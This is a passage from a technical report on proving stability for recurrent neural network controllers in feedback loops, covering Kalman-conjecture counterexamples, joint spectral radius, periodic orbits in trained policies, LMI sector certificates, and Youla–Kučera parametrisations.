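Rudolf Kalman conjectured in 1957 that this could not happen for a wide class of loops. In these loops, a linear plant receives the input u = −N(y), where the slope of N always lies between 0 and S. He conjectured that if the loop is stable for every linear rule u = −ky with k from 0 to S, then it is stable from every starting state for every such N. The saturated double integrator narrowly fails this condition because it drifts when k = 0. If the conjecture were true, computing eigenvalues over a range of slopes would be enough to check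 a nonlinear controller of this kind.

The conjecture holds for continuous-time plants with up to three states. In discrete time it already fails with two, as Heath, Carrasco and de la Sen (2015), in *Second-order counterexamples to the discrete-time Kalman conjecture*, showed. One of their examples is

y_{t+1} = 1.8y_t − 0.81y_{t−1} + u_t,  u_t = −2.1·sat(y_t),

where sat cuts its argument off at ±1. With a linear rule u = −ky, the characteristic equation is λ² − (1.8 − k)λ + 0.81 = 0, and the spectral radius is 0.9 for every k from 0 to 3.6. The saturated loop nevertheless has a cycle of four steps, with outputs of about 1.28, 1.03, −1.28 and −1.03. Small disturbances die out at the origin, and nearby states are drawn to the cycle as well, so the starting state determines which of the two behaviours occurs.

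Stability can also depend on whether the saturation is symmetric. Heath and colleagues give another two-state loop that is stable from every starting state if the saturation has equal limits on both sides, but has a stable three-step cycle if the limits are −2 and 1. A constant disturbance or a new target can cause such an asymmetry by moving the resting point away from the middle of the activation function. A controller tested only around zero may therefore oscillate under a constant load.

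*Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (2020) gives a general way to construct such examples, building a destabilising function for any plant that meets a certain phase condition. Checking every fixed slope is still useful because a single unstable slope rules out a stability guarantee for the whole class. Proving global stability requires a stronger tool, the sector certificates in the next section.

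### Matrices that change at every step

In a gated network, multiplicative factors called gates control how much of the old activity each unit keeps. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a common example. Selective state-space models such as Mamba recompute their matrices from each input. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) describes the resulting recurrence as linear in the hidden state, with the data determining the sequence of matrices.

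*Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) distinguishes between gates computed from the input and gates computed from the hidden state, which make the recurrence nonlinear. The distinction matters much less in a closed loop, because the network's input is the plant's output, which depends on earlier hidden states. A loop with input gates is therefore nonlinear too.

At an equilibrium the gates are constant and the linearisation procedure applies. If the plant output and hidden state are both zero there, the derivatives of the gates drop out, because each one multiplies a zero. It is then enough to fix the gates at their equilibrium values and compute the spectral radius. Away from equilibrium, the matrix changes from step to step, and the eigenvalues of the individual matrices can mislead. Consider

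M₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]],  M₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice gives zero. But M₂ sends (1, 0) to (0, 2), and M₁ sends (0, 2) to (4, 0). Alternating the two, starting with M₂, therefore multiplies the state (1, 0) by 4 every two steps, or by about a million in 20 steps.

The same can happen with the double integrator. The gains (3, 3.4) and (0.1, 0.15) each stabilise it under full measurement, with spectral radii of 0.77 and 0.97. If a controller alternates between them, the product of the two loop matrices has an eigenvalue of −4.0, so the motion again grows fourfold every two steps.

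The joint spectral radius measures the worst case. Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang introduced it in 1960, as *Polynomial Norms* (2017) recounts. For a finite set of matrices, it is the limit, as l grows, of the largest value of

‖M_{j₁}M_{j₂}…M_{j_l}‖^{1/l}

over all products of l matrices from the set. The state decays under every possible order of the matrices exactly when this number is below 1, a standard result that *Data-driven stability analysis of switched affine systems* (2021) restates. Computing it exactly is hard in general, but bounds are easy to get. The spectral radius of any product of length l, raised to the power 1/l, is a lower bound. The largest norm of a single matrix is an upper bound, in whatever norm one chooses. For M₁ and M₂ both bounds equal 2, so the joint spectral radius is 2.

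A value below 1 proves that a gated loop decays, provided that the set contains every matrix that can occur. A value above 1 does not prove that the loop diverges, because the matrices may never occur in an order that causes growth. Decay is harder to prove when gates are near 1 and therefore retain memory for a long time. According to *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026), an existing stability condition for GRU networks contains 1/(1 − g), where g is an upper bound on the retention gate, and this quantity grows without limit as g approaches 1.

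#### Weights that change during use

If training changes the weights only between episodes, the matrix stays fixed within each episode and the ordinary eigenvalue test applies to each episode. If a network learns while it acts, holding the weights constant for long enough between changes restores the stability guarantee. Suppose every loop matrix M in use satisfies ‖Mᵗ‖ ≤ τγᵗ with γ < 1. Holding each matrix for n steps shrinks the state if τγⁿ < 1, or n > ln τ / ln(1/γ), so greater early growth τ requires a longer hold. Holding M₁ and M₂ for two steps each removes the growth completely.

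One can also count the weights as part of the state. If the learning rule stops when the error is zero, the weights stay constant once the plant has reached its target, whatever their values. The enlarged Jacobian then has an eigenvalue of 1 for each weight, a case the linearisation theorem does not cover. If the rest of the loop has a spectral radius below 1 and the updates shrink with the error, a small disturbance still dies out. The error decays geometrically, so the weights move only a small total distance.

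### Loops that settle into a cycle

On a cycle, the Jacobian also varies by step, but in a known order, so there is no need to consider the worst case over all orders. Each state on a cycle of T steps is a fixed point of the map that advances the loop by T steps. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of that map is the product J_{T−1}…J₁J₀ of the Jacobians along the cycle. Nearby states converge to the cycle if all eigenvalues of this product lie inside the unit circle, and the cycle is unstable if any eigenvalue lies outside.

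In the four-step example of Heath and colleagues, the saturation has slope zero at every point of the cycle, so each Jacobian is that of the plant alone, with both eigenvalues at 0.9. The product of the four Jacobians has eigenvalues of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so the cycle is stable. On the 12-step cycle of the double integrator, the force is at its limit throughout, so the product is A¹². Its eigenvalues are exactly 1, so the test is inconclusive. Shifting all twelve positions by 0.05 gives another cycle.

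#### Cycles in game-playing policies

Trained policies can also settle into cycles. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba models on two kinds of task, using a gradient method for some policies and an evolutionary search for others. In the first kind, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 maze while seeing only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. In the second, it plays Procgen video games, which have randomly generated levels.

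The agents played several episodes on the same maze or level. The environment reset after each episode, but the network kept its hidden state and could use what it had learned. After a few episodes, the hidden state traced the same closed loop in each episode. The gap between the start and end of the loop was about 10⁻⁵.

To test stability, Li and colleagues ran two copies of the same policy, one with a tiny disturbance, and tracked the distance δ between their states. Their measure is essentially the average of ln(δ_{t+1}/δ_t) over 1,000 steps, which is negative when the copies converge and positive when they separate. For a linear loop and a typical disturbance, this average tends to ln ρ(P), so the measure extends the eigenvalue test to loops for which we can't write down a matrix. In the maze with a GRU, and in the game Jumper with both a GRU and Mamba, the values clustered below zero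 for trained policies and lay above zero for random networks.

The evidence is stronger for the network than for the whole loop. In a maze with four possible moves, a tiny disturbance of the hidden state usually doesn't change any move. The disturbed and undisturbed networks then receive identical observations, so the measure captures only how the network responds to a fixed input sequence.

The episode resets explain much of the periodicity. They return the agent to the same start, so a settled policy receives nearly the same observations in every episode. Li and colleagues prove that if each step multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most a fixed number λ < 1, a periodic input drives the network to a single periodic orbit. Over a period of T steps, distances are multiplied by at most λᵀ, so the map from the start of one period to the start of the next has exactly one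 fixed point. The theorem treats the observations as a given input. A stable linear controller would also cycle if someone returned the mass to position 1 every 50 steps without resetting the hidden state.

Li and colleagues argue that resets alone are not enough, because the network must also choose the actions that produce the observations. They started a trained GRU from 100,000 random hidden states, repeatedly fed it a recorded observation sequence, and checked whether its actions matched the recorded ones. Most of the resulting orbits produced different actions, and the orbits that matched formed small clusters. This supports their argument, but it also limits where the theorem applies. A network that contracted everywhere would have only one orbit for a given input sequence, so the contraction can hold only in separate regions.

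As further evidence, they computed the eigenvalues of a local Jacobian at 50 successive steps of one GRU agent's cycle and found only negative real parts. This check leaves out the environment, and stable matrices at every step can still have an unstable product, as M₁ and M₂ show. It also applies the continuous-time rule to the change in h per step, so an eigenvalue of −1.5 in the discrete update becomes −2.5 and passes, although the update is unstable. The correct test would use the product of the full Jacobians over one episode, including the reset.

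Recovery was slower in two games with many moving opponents, Bossfight and Bigfish, where the observations repeat less exactly. Li and colleagues do not extend their finding to tasks without episodes, where they expect fixed points or chaos may occur instead. When a controller must bring a mass to rest, the system has to settle at a fixed point rather than in a cycle.

### A plant known only from data

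If nobody has the plant's equations, recorded inputs and outputs can replace them. The network's weights are known, so only the plant has to be estimated. For the double integrator,

y_{t+1} = 2y_t − y_{t−1} + u_{t−1},

and a regression on three past values recovers the coefficients. Putting the estimated plant into the joint matrix gives an estimated spectral radius. This is safer than fitting a growth rate to the measured outputs, because the joint matrix also contains hidden units whose activity grows without yet affecting the force.

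Data recorded while a controller is running may not be enough to identify the plant. Under the rule u_t = −ky_t, the readings satisfy y_{t+1} = 2y_t − (1 + k)y_{t−1}. No regression can separate the effect of the reading y_{t−1} from that of the force u_{t−1}, because the force is always −k times the reading. The combined coefficients still give the eigenvalues of the loop that produced the data, but they do not predict how the plant would behave under another controller. Adding small random pushes to the force makes it possible to separate the two effects.

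The estimate also has an error, and the previous section showed that an error of one part in a thousand can matter. A sound test therefore computes the spectral radius for every plant consistent with the data, or at least a dense sample of them, and passes the controller only if all values are below 1. If the plant is nonlinear, the fitted matrices describe it only near the states in the recording. Without a fitted model, one can start the real system twice from almost the same state and check whether the runs converge, as Li and colleagues did in simulation. Sensor noise limits how small a difference this method can detect.

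| Case | Test | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear plant and network | ρ(P) < 1 | Decay from every start |
| Smooth nonlinear network at an equilibrium | ρ(J) < 1 with the slopes at that equilibrium | Return from nearby starts |
| ρ(J) = 1 | None from linearisation; examine higher-order terms or find a Lyapunov function | Depends on the method |
| Bounded force, plant eigenvalue outside the unit circle | ρ(J) < 1, plus a bound on the recoverable states | Return from nearby starts, never from all |
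| Activation slopes anywhere in a range | ρ < 1 for every fixed slope | No guarantee; a failure rules out stability for the whole class |
| Gates or weights that change at each step | Joint spectral radius below 1 | Decay under any order of the matrices |
| Repeating cycle | Eigenvalues of the product of Jacobians over one period | Return to the cycle from nearby states |
| Plant known only from data | ρ < 1 for every plant consistent with the data | Stability, if the error bounds are right |

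## Proving stability for a network with nonlinear activations

Linearising a nonlinear loop proves only that it returns to its target from nearby states. Checking stability for every fixed activation slope does not extend the proof to distant states, because the Kalman conjecture, which claimed that this check was enough, is false. A proof for distant states needs a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that falls at every step. If the plant is linear, a computer can search for one by solving a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a convex condition on matrices.

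### Separating the activations from the rest of the loop

The network h_{t+1} = φ(W h_t + m y_{t+1}), u_t = zᵀh_t is linear except for φ. Let ζ = (x, h) be the joint state, v the vector of inputs to the activation functions and w the vector of their outputs. The loop then consists of a linear system and the activations:

ζ_{t+1} = A₀ζ_t + B₀w_t,  v_t = C₀ζ_t,  w_t = φ(v_t),

A₀ = [[A, Bzᵀ], [0, 0]],  B₀ = [[0], [I]],  C₀ = [mCA, W + mCBzᵀ].

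If φ is the identity, the matrix that advances ζ is A₀ + B₀C₀, which is the joint matrix P. If every activation function returns zero, the matrix is A₀.

### From a sector bound to a matrix inequality

The first step replaces the activation function by an inequality. A function lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph lies between the lines αv and βv, or

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0.

Both tanh and the rectified linear function (ReLU) lie in the sector [0, 1], so w(v − w) ≥ 0 for each unit. Multiplying each unit's inequality by a non-negative number and adding the results gives wᵀΛ(v − w) ≥ 0, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of these multipliers.

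The second step chooses a quadratic Lyapunov function V(ζ) = ζᵀXζ, with X positive definite. If V(ζ_{t+1}) ≤ γ²V(ζ_t) at every step for some γ < 1, then

‖ζ_t‖ ≤ √κ(X)·γᵗ‖ζ_0‖,

where κ(X) is the condition number of X. The bound holds from every starting state.

V has to fall only for pairs (ζ, w) that satisfy the sector inequality. The S-lemma, a result about quadratic inequalities, turns this restricted condition into an unrestricted one. It asks for a Λ such that, for all ζ and w,

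V(A₀ζ + B₀w) − γ²V(ζ) + 2wᵀΛ(C₀ζ − w) ≤ 0.

Wherever the sector inequality holds, the last term is non-negative, so the first two terms sum to at most zero. If V decreases for every allowed w, a suitable Λ always exists when there is a single activation, but may not exist when there are several.

The left side is a quadratic form in ζ and w, so it is never positive exactly when the matrix

[[A₀ᵀXA₀ − γ²X, A₀ᵀXB₀ + C₀ᵀΛ], [B₀ᵀXA₀ + ΛC₀, B₀ᵀXB₀ − 2Λ]]

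has no positive eigenvalue. For fixed weights and fixed γ, the unknowns X and Λ enter this matrix linearly, which makes the condition an LMI. For the double integrator and a network of 100 units, the matrix has 202 rows.

### One state and one activation

For a loop with one state, ζ⁺ = aζ + bφ(cζ), the LMI can be solved by hand. Set X = 1 and let γ be just below 1. The matrix becomes

[[a² − 1, ab + λc], [ab + λc, b² − 2λ]],

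and it must be negative definite for some λ > 0. The upper left entry requires |a| < 1. The determinant must be positive, which means

c²λ² − 2(1 − a² − abc)λ + b² < 0.

A positive λ satisfies this exactly when 1 − a² − abc > |bc|. For bc > 0 the inequality factors into (1 + a)(1 − a − bc) > 0, and for bc < 0 into (1 − a)(1 + a + bc) > 0. Combined with |a| < 1, both cases reduce to |a + bc| < 1. The certificate therefore exists exactly when

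|a| < 1 and |a + bc| < 1.

These are the stability conditions for the two edges of the sector, φ = 0 and φ(v) = v.

In larger loops, stability at both edges is necessary but not sufficient. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* that a solution requires the slope-zero and slope-one matrices to share a quadratic Lyapunov function. The saturated two-state loop of Heath and colleagues has a spectral radius of 0.9 at both edges but can cycle forever, so its two matrices cannot share such a function.

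### Why a plain tanh network gets no global certificate

In the network above, the force reaches the plant only through the activations, so the matrix A₀ is block triangular. Its eigenvalues are those of the plant's A together with N zeros. A certificate for the sector [0, 1] therefore requires ρ(A) < 1, so the plant must be stable without control. The double integrator does not meet this condition, and no choice of weights yields a certificate for it.

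The sector [0, 1] contains the function φ = 0, and a network with that activation applies no force. A proof that covers the whole sector would also prove that the uncontrolled plant is stable. Adding constraints on the activations' slopes, as Gu and colleagues suggest, generally makes certificates less conservative, but it does not help here because the zero function also satisfies every constraint that holds for all functions with slopes between 0 and 1.

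For tanh, the failure is partly due to the limits of a bounded force (see the previous section). Even the double integrator, which such a force can bring back from any distance, cannot return at an exponential rate. If the force never exceeds U, halving an initial velocity v₀ takes at least v₀/(2U) steps, whereas a global certificate would give one bound on the number of steps for all v₀.

With ReLUs, the same obstruction can prevent the LMI from certifying a loop that is globally stable. If one ReLU receives v and another receives −v, the difference of their outputs is v. A network with twice as many units can therefore reproduce controller 1 from the section on rank-one networks, which brings the mass to rest from every state. The LMI still cannot certify this loop, because it treats the two units as independent and allows both to output zero at once.

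### Linear paths around the activations

One remedy is to let part of the signal bypass the activations. Gu and colleagues use a controller of the form

h_{t+1} = A_K h_t + B₁w_t + B₂y_t,
u_t = C₁h_t + D₁w_t + D₂y_t,
v_t = C₂h_t + D₃y_t,  w_t = φ(v_t).

If w is zero, the network reduces to a linear dynamic controller with matrices A_K, B₂, C₁ and D₂. A certificate for the sector [0, 1] requires this linear controller to stabilise the plant on its own. For the double integrator with a position sensor, the linear controller must therefore have memory.

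Suppose the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u has the control u = −0.5x − 0.5·tanh(x). Then a = 0.7 and a + bc = 0.2, so the loop has a global certificate. With λ = 0.5, the matrix is [[−0.51, 0.15], [0.15, −0.75]], which is negative definite. Without the −0.5x term in the control, a would be 1.2 and no certificate would exist. But that term makes u unbounded, so the proof no longer applies if the actuator saturates.

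Another remedy is an activation function whose sector excludes zero. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) certifies a controller with no linear path for the same plant. Its two units use a leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0.5 for negative ones and so lies in the sector [0.5, 1]. The certificate also bounds the cost, a discounted sum of x² + 0.05u². The bound is 1.30x₀² and the exact cost is 1.07x₀², so the sector description overstates the cost by about 21%.

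### Certificates for a limited region

A tanh network without linear paths can still have a certificate for a limited region of starting states. As long as |v| ≤ v̄, tanh lies in the narrower sector [tanh(v̄)/v̄, 1], which excludes zero. For example, if the control u = −tanh(x) is applied to the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the loop is stable when the sector's lower slope is above 0.2, which holds for v̄ below 4.9995. At |x| = 4.9995, tanh(x) = 0.2x, so the control exactly cancels the plant's growth and the state does not change. The certificate therefore covers every starting state from which this loop returns to zero.

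With more than one state, the proof must also show that the activation inputs stay within their limits. It uses the ellipsoid {ζ : V(ζ) ≤ 1}, which lies inside the limits if

cᵢX⁻¹cᵢᵀ ≤ v̄ᵢ²

for every unit i, where cᵢ is the i-th row of C₀. Since V falls at every step, a state that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it, and the local sector remains valid. If ρ(P) < 1, a certificate of this kind always exists for small enough limits, because the sector shrinks towards the single line w = v. Larger limits admit larger deviations but widen the sector, and eventually the LMI has no solution.

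Some limits on a unit's input hold whatever the state of the plant. In the two-unit tanh version of controller 1, the second unit receives the first unit's previous activity, which always lies between −1 and 1, so its sector is [0.76, 1] however far away the mass is. The first unit's input is the position, and for positions up to 2 its sector is [0.48, 1]. The loop is stable for every fixed pair of slopes in these two ranges, which is necessary for a certificate but does not guarantee one.

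La Bella and colleagues use a more flexible regional condition. Consider first an activation that clips its input at ±1. Its output w lies between v and any number g with |g| ≤ 1. Choosing g as a linear function of the state, g = kᵀζ, gives

(v − w)(w − kᵀζ) ≥ 0 wherever |kᵀζ| ≤ 1.

The ordinary sector [0, 1] is the case k = 0. If k is free for each unit, the solver can replace the zero-slope edge with a weaker feedback that does not saturate in the region. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −1.2x clipped at ±1, any gain between 0.2 and 1.2 stabilises the plant. A gain of k stays unsaturated up to |x| = 1/k, so the certified region can come arbitrarily close to the hard limit of |x| = 5.

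For tanh, La Bella and colleagues add the difference between clipping and tanh as a second function with its own sector, which for tanh is about [0, 0.24]. Their theorems concern a plant modelled by a recurrent network under linear feedback from its state. A plain recurrent controller on a linear plant leads to the same equations, since

ζ_{t+1} = Pζ_t − B₀(v_t − φ(v_t)).

The conditions therefore apply to the tanh controllers in this report, with P as the slope-one matrix.

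*Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025) extends regional conditions to loops with an observer and bounded disturbances. The range in which the regional sector holds must then also cover the estimation error and the disturbance, so the controller may allow only smaller deviations.

### Training inside a certified set

An LMI can check a network whose weights are fixed, but during training the weights are unknown too. The condition then contains products of the weights and the unknown X, which make it non-convex. Gu and colleagues developed a way around this problem that later work builds on. They mention two earlier methods that also trained recurrent controllers under stability conditions, one by Anderson and colleagues in 2007 and one by Knight and Anderson in 2011. Those methods assumed a known reward, and because their conditions were not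 convex, they confined each update to a small box around the current weights.

Gu and colleagues first shift the sector so that it is symmetric. For the sector [0, 1], the new activation output w̃ = 2w − v lies between −v and v. The linear part then becomes ζ⁺ = Ãζ + B̃w̃, v = C̃ζ, where Ã is the loop's matrix with every slope at ½. With S = [[Ã, B̃], [C̃, 0]], the stability condition reads

Sᵀ·diag(X, Λ)·S ⪯ diag(γ²X, Λ),

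where ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. A Schur complement rewrites this so that the weights in S enter linearly, but the new condition contains both X and its inverse Q = X⁻¹. To remove X, they use the inequality

Q⁻¹ ⪰ 2X̄ − X̄QX̄,

where X̄ is the value of X from the previous training step. For a single number, the right side is the tangent to the curve 1/q at q = 1/x̄, which lies below the curve everywhere else. They treat Λ in the same way. The result is a convex condition on the weights, Q and Λ⁻¹ together. Every network that satisfies it is stable, but it excludes some networks that the original condition would accept.

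Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the policy gradient, the direction in which the expected reward rises, from simulated episodes, and move the weights along it.
2. Project the new weights onto the convex set, which means finding a nearby point that satisfies the LMI. Use the solution to update X̄ and Λ̄.

The tangent touches the curve at the latest solution, so that solution also satisfies the next LMI and the projection always has a feasible point. Every projected network has a stability certificate, so the closed loop is provably stable during training as well as afterwards.

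Gu and colleagues tested this method on six tasks against the same policy gradient without projection. They used tanh networks, ran each experiment with three random seeds, and reported rewards as learning curves. The table gives the required decay rate γ and the outcomes.

| Task | Plant states | Measured | γ | With projection | Without projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, linearised | 2 | angle | 1 | high reward after the first few projections | slower; some runs diverge |
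| Inverted pendulum, nonlinear | 2 | angle | 1 | high reward after the first few projections | slower; some runs diverge |
| Cart and pole | 4 | cart position, pole angle | 0.98 | best reward after one step | lower final reward; some runs diverge |
| Pendubot (two-link pendulum) | 4 | both angles | 0.98 | high reward early, then further gains | lower final reward; some runs diverge |
| Vehicle steering | 4 | distance to lane edge, heading | 0.98 | best reward after one step | slower, but converges |
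| Power grid with 10 generators | 20 | 10 phases | 0.98 | best reward after one step | lower final reward; some runs diverge |

In the two pendulum tasks, γ = 1 by itself guarantees only that the state stays bounded. The projected method also has an advantage in the comparison, because projection uses the plant's equations and plain policy gradient does not. The first X̄ comes from a standard design method for linear controllers. The projected method reaches the best reward after one projection, which suggests that much of its performance comes from this model-based start, but the experiments include no linear controller designed from the same equations.

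### A convex condition that loses nothing

The tangent approximation is unnecessary for a linear plant. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) gives the controller as many internal states as the plant and replaces the controller's weights and X with new variables. The stability condition is exactly linear in these variables, and explicit formulas recover the weights. Every controller that satisfies the original sector condition also satisfies this convex condition, which still has the sector condition's conservatism, including the slope-zero requirement.

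The new variables also remove the freedom to choose hidden coordinates, which can split the stabilising set into two pieces. The certified set is convex in these variables, so it has only one piece, and the recovery formulas determine the hidden coordinates.

Their controller is a recurrent equilibrium network, in which the activations also feed each other within a single time step:

w_t = φ(C₂h_t + D₄w_t + D₃y_t).

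Since w appears on both sides, the controller must solve this equation at every step. For activations with suitably bounded slopes, the stability LMI also guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution. Setting D₄ = 0 gives the form that Gu and colleagues used.

On a nonlinear inverted pendulum, an equilibrium network with four activations earned a slightly higher reward than the earlier type of network with eight. The pendulum requires a further compromise because its nonlinearity introduces a multiplier that multiplies other unknowns, so the problem is not convex in all of them together. Junnarkar and colleagues instead alternate between two convex problems, one with that multiplier fixed and one with the controller fixed.

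### When the plant's equations are uncertain

All these certificates assume that A, B and C are known. Gu and colleagues relax this assumption by splitting the plant into a known linear part and an unknown part Δ. Δ need only satisfy an integral quadratic constraint, which is an inequality on its inputs and outputs summed over time. Such constraints can describe unmodelled dynamics as well as static errors. This adds another multiplier to the LMI, and a solution proves stability for every plant whose Δ satisfies the constraint.

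A gain error, for example, can be treated in the LMI as one more activation. If the true force is (1 + δ)u with |δ| ≤ b, the extra force q = δu satisfies q² ≤ b²u², which is a sector bound [−b, b]. This bound also allows δ to change at every step, so the certificate proves more than the gain margins do. The test may therefore fail for a loop that is stable under every constant gain in the range.

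For the nonlinear pendulum, Gu and colleagues treat the difference between the angle and its sine as the unknown part. They bound it with the sector [0, 0.41] for angles up to 1.4 radians, so the proof applies only to motions that stay within this range.

Junnarkar and colleagues also tested a plant model learned from data. They trained a small network to predict the pendulum's next state, with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷, and then trained a controller with a certificate for that model. On the true pendulum, the controller reached the target from all 49 starting states tested. Its reward was close to that of a controller certified with the true equations. But the proof covers only the learned model. Extending it to the true pendulum would require a bound on the model's error and an LMI that accounts for it.

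*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) also starts from a plant modelled by a recurrent network, in continuous time. It designs a feedback law and an observer separately through LMIs. Each must be contracting, meaning that any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially. The combined loop is then exponentially stable, so a form of the separation principle holds for these nonlinear plants. It also gives exact conditions for the LMIs to have solutions, which parallel the classical conditions for stabilising and observing a linear plant.

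Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, allow a plant model that multiplies the state by network functions of the input. They guarantee local stability, but their controller has no memory and needs measurements of the whole state.

### Certifying larger networks

The projection in Gu and colleagues' method takes much longer to compute as networks grow. The number of unknowns rises with the square of the network's size, and solvers usually take time proportional to the cube of that number. By this rule, doubling the network's size multiplies the computing time by 64. Going from the 16 activations in most of their tasks to the 100 units of Ger and Barak's network, with the hidden state enlarged in proportion, would multiply it by about 60,000.

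Certifying only the finished network avoids repeated projections. Calafiore and El Ghaoui train first, then solve the LMI with the weights fixed. If the LMI has no solution, they retrain with a penalty for violating it. This procedure does not guarantee that training will find a certifiable network. Their controllers are also static, since they solve an implicit equation for the activations at each step but carry no state forward. Such controllers cannot damp a mass using position readings alone. Calafiore and El Ghaoui leave dynamic controllers to future work.

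Nonlinear control can provably outperform linear control when the force is limited. For the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and starting states spread evenly between −1 and 1, two ReLUs can produce the force −1.5x clipped at ±1. The expected sum of squared states is then 0.361. For any linear controller that respects the limit without clipping, even one with memory, the sum is at least 0.417. The ReLU controller is itself a clipped linear gain. It has no global sector certificate because the plant is unstable, and the proof calculates the plant's motion directly.

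In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to satisfy an LMI during training. They first train an observer network without an LMI, penalizing it at sampled estimation errors where the Lyapunov function doesn't fall fast enough. They then fine-tune the weights to push the largest eigenvalue of the LMI matrix below zero. Finding that eigenvalue takes much less computation than solving for a new certificate at every step.

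For a model of the X-29 aircraft, a direct LMI solver found a solution for an observer with 9 neurons in under a second, but found none for 128 neurons and failed for 576. Gradient descent on the LMI alone certified the observer with 576 neurons in 2,210 seconds. The two-stage method took 895 seconds and reduced the estimation error from 0.266 to 0.223 metres. The first stage alone took 100 seconds, but its error was 1.03 metres and it produced no global certificate.

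The certificate covers the observer's error, not the whole control loop, and it depends on the nominal model. When Wang and colleagues randomly changed the aircraft's A and C matrices by 50% of their norms, the loop with the largest network stayed within the allowed range in 56 of 100 trials, compared with 49 for a linear observer. They also describe how to apply the two stages to the recurrent controllers of Gu and colleagues, using sampled joint states instead of estimation errors, but report no experiments with them.

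## Network designs that keep the loop stable for every weight setting

The projection that Gu and colleagues use restores stability after each training step, but the computation it requires grows steeply with the size of the network. The alternative is to write the controller in a form where no choice of weights can destabilise the loop, so gradient descent can change every weight freely. For linear plants this form dates from the 1970s, when Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera each found a way to describe all the linear controllers that stabilise a given plant.

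### A network that sees only prediction errors

The Youla–Kučera construction starts from an observer-based controller that already stabilises the plant and adds a force v to its output:

x̂_{t+1} = A x̂_t + B u_t + L ỹ_t,  ỹ_t = y_t − C x̂_t,
u_t = −K x̂_t + v_t.

The force v comes from a trainable system, called Q, whose only input is the prediction error ỹ. The observer must receive the total force u, including v. If Q is linear, it has the form

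q_{t+1} = A_q q_t + B_q ỹ_t,  v_t = C_q q_t + D_q ỹ_t.

As in the separation principle, the force cancels from the equation for the estimation error e = x − x̂, which leaves e_{t+1} = (A − LC)e_t and ỹ_t = Ce_t. In the coordinates (x, q, e) the joint matrix is

P = [[A − BK, BC_q, BK + BD_qC], [0, A_q, B_qC], [0, 0, A − LC]].

All blocks below the diagonal are zero, so the eigenvalues of P are those of A − BK, A_q and A − LC. The weights B_q, C_q and D_q do not affect these eigenvalues, so training cannot destabilise the loop as long as A_q stays stable.

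The zeros arise because the observer includes the force from Q in its prediction. When this force moves the plant, the prediction shifts by the same amount. The prediction error therefore doesn't change, so no signal travels from Q through the plant and back to Q.

The earlier observer-based controller for the double integrator, with K = [0.25, 1] and L = [1, 0.25]ᵀ, has all four joint eigenvalues at 0.5. If Q is a plain gain D acting on the prediction error, they stay at 0.5 for every D. If the gain acts on the position reading instead, the loop is stable only for D between −0.75 and 0.25. Even a stable loop can respond badly when D is large. With Q = D = 100, a mass that starts at rest at position 1, with an initial estimate of zero, moves out to position 101 before it comes back.

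The construction also removes the gaps in the stabilising set. Two stable systems in parallel form another stable system, so the average of two permitted Qs is itself permitted, whereas averaging the weights of two stabilising networks can give an unstable loop. Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, write the response of plant state and force to disturbances w as

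T₀w + T₁Q(T₂w),

where T₀, T₁ and T₂ are fixed, stable linear systems. For linear Q, a quadratic cost is therefore convex in the weights that Q puts on past prediction errors, though not in A_q, B_q and C_q.

### Why no stabilising linear controller is left out

Take any linear controller that stabilises the plant, run the observer beside it, and define v as the difference between its force and −Kx̂. The system that turns ỹ into v is the required Q. To see whether it is stable, replace the controller's reading y by Cx̂ + ỹ. The observer and controller then follow

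x̂_{t+1} = A x̂_t + B u_t + L ỹ_t,  reading = C x̂_t + ỹ_t.

These are the equations of the original closed loop, with x̂ in place of x and ỹ acting as a disturbance on the state and the sensor. So A_q is the joint matrix of the original loop, and it is stable exactly when that loop is. For controller 1 from the section on rank-one networks, A_q has three eigenvalues equal to 2/3.

Reproducing a network of N units this way takes extra memory, because Q needs n + N states, or 102 for the double integrator and a network of 100 units. The eigenvalues of the base controller also remain in P. For example, a suitable Q can reproduce the forces of controller 2, which bring the mass to a complete stop, while P keeps its four eigenvalues of 0.5. From the usual start, with the observer and Q both at zero, those modes never appear in the motion of the mass.

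*No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) uses a related construction, perturbing one stabilising controller to reach stabilising controllers of every order. The corresponding Youla parameters form a vector space. The paper shows that there are no spurious local minima when the network has as many units as the plant has states, which answers the question Zheng and colleagues left open for networks of that size.

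### Contraction, and a nonlinear Q that always has it

A nonlinear Q needs a replacement for the condition on A_q. The usual choice is contraction. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories with the same input, starting from states a and b, satisfy

|x_tᵃ − x_tᵇ| ≤ βαᵗ|a − b|

for some β > 0 and some α between 0 and 1, excluding 1. It forgets its initial state exponentially, whatever the input. For a linear system this is the same as a spectral radius below 1. Results of this kind usually also require a Lipschitz bound γ: when the input sequence changes, the output changes by at most γ times as much, measured by the root of the summed squares and apart from the effect of initial states.

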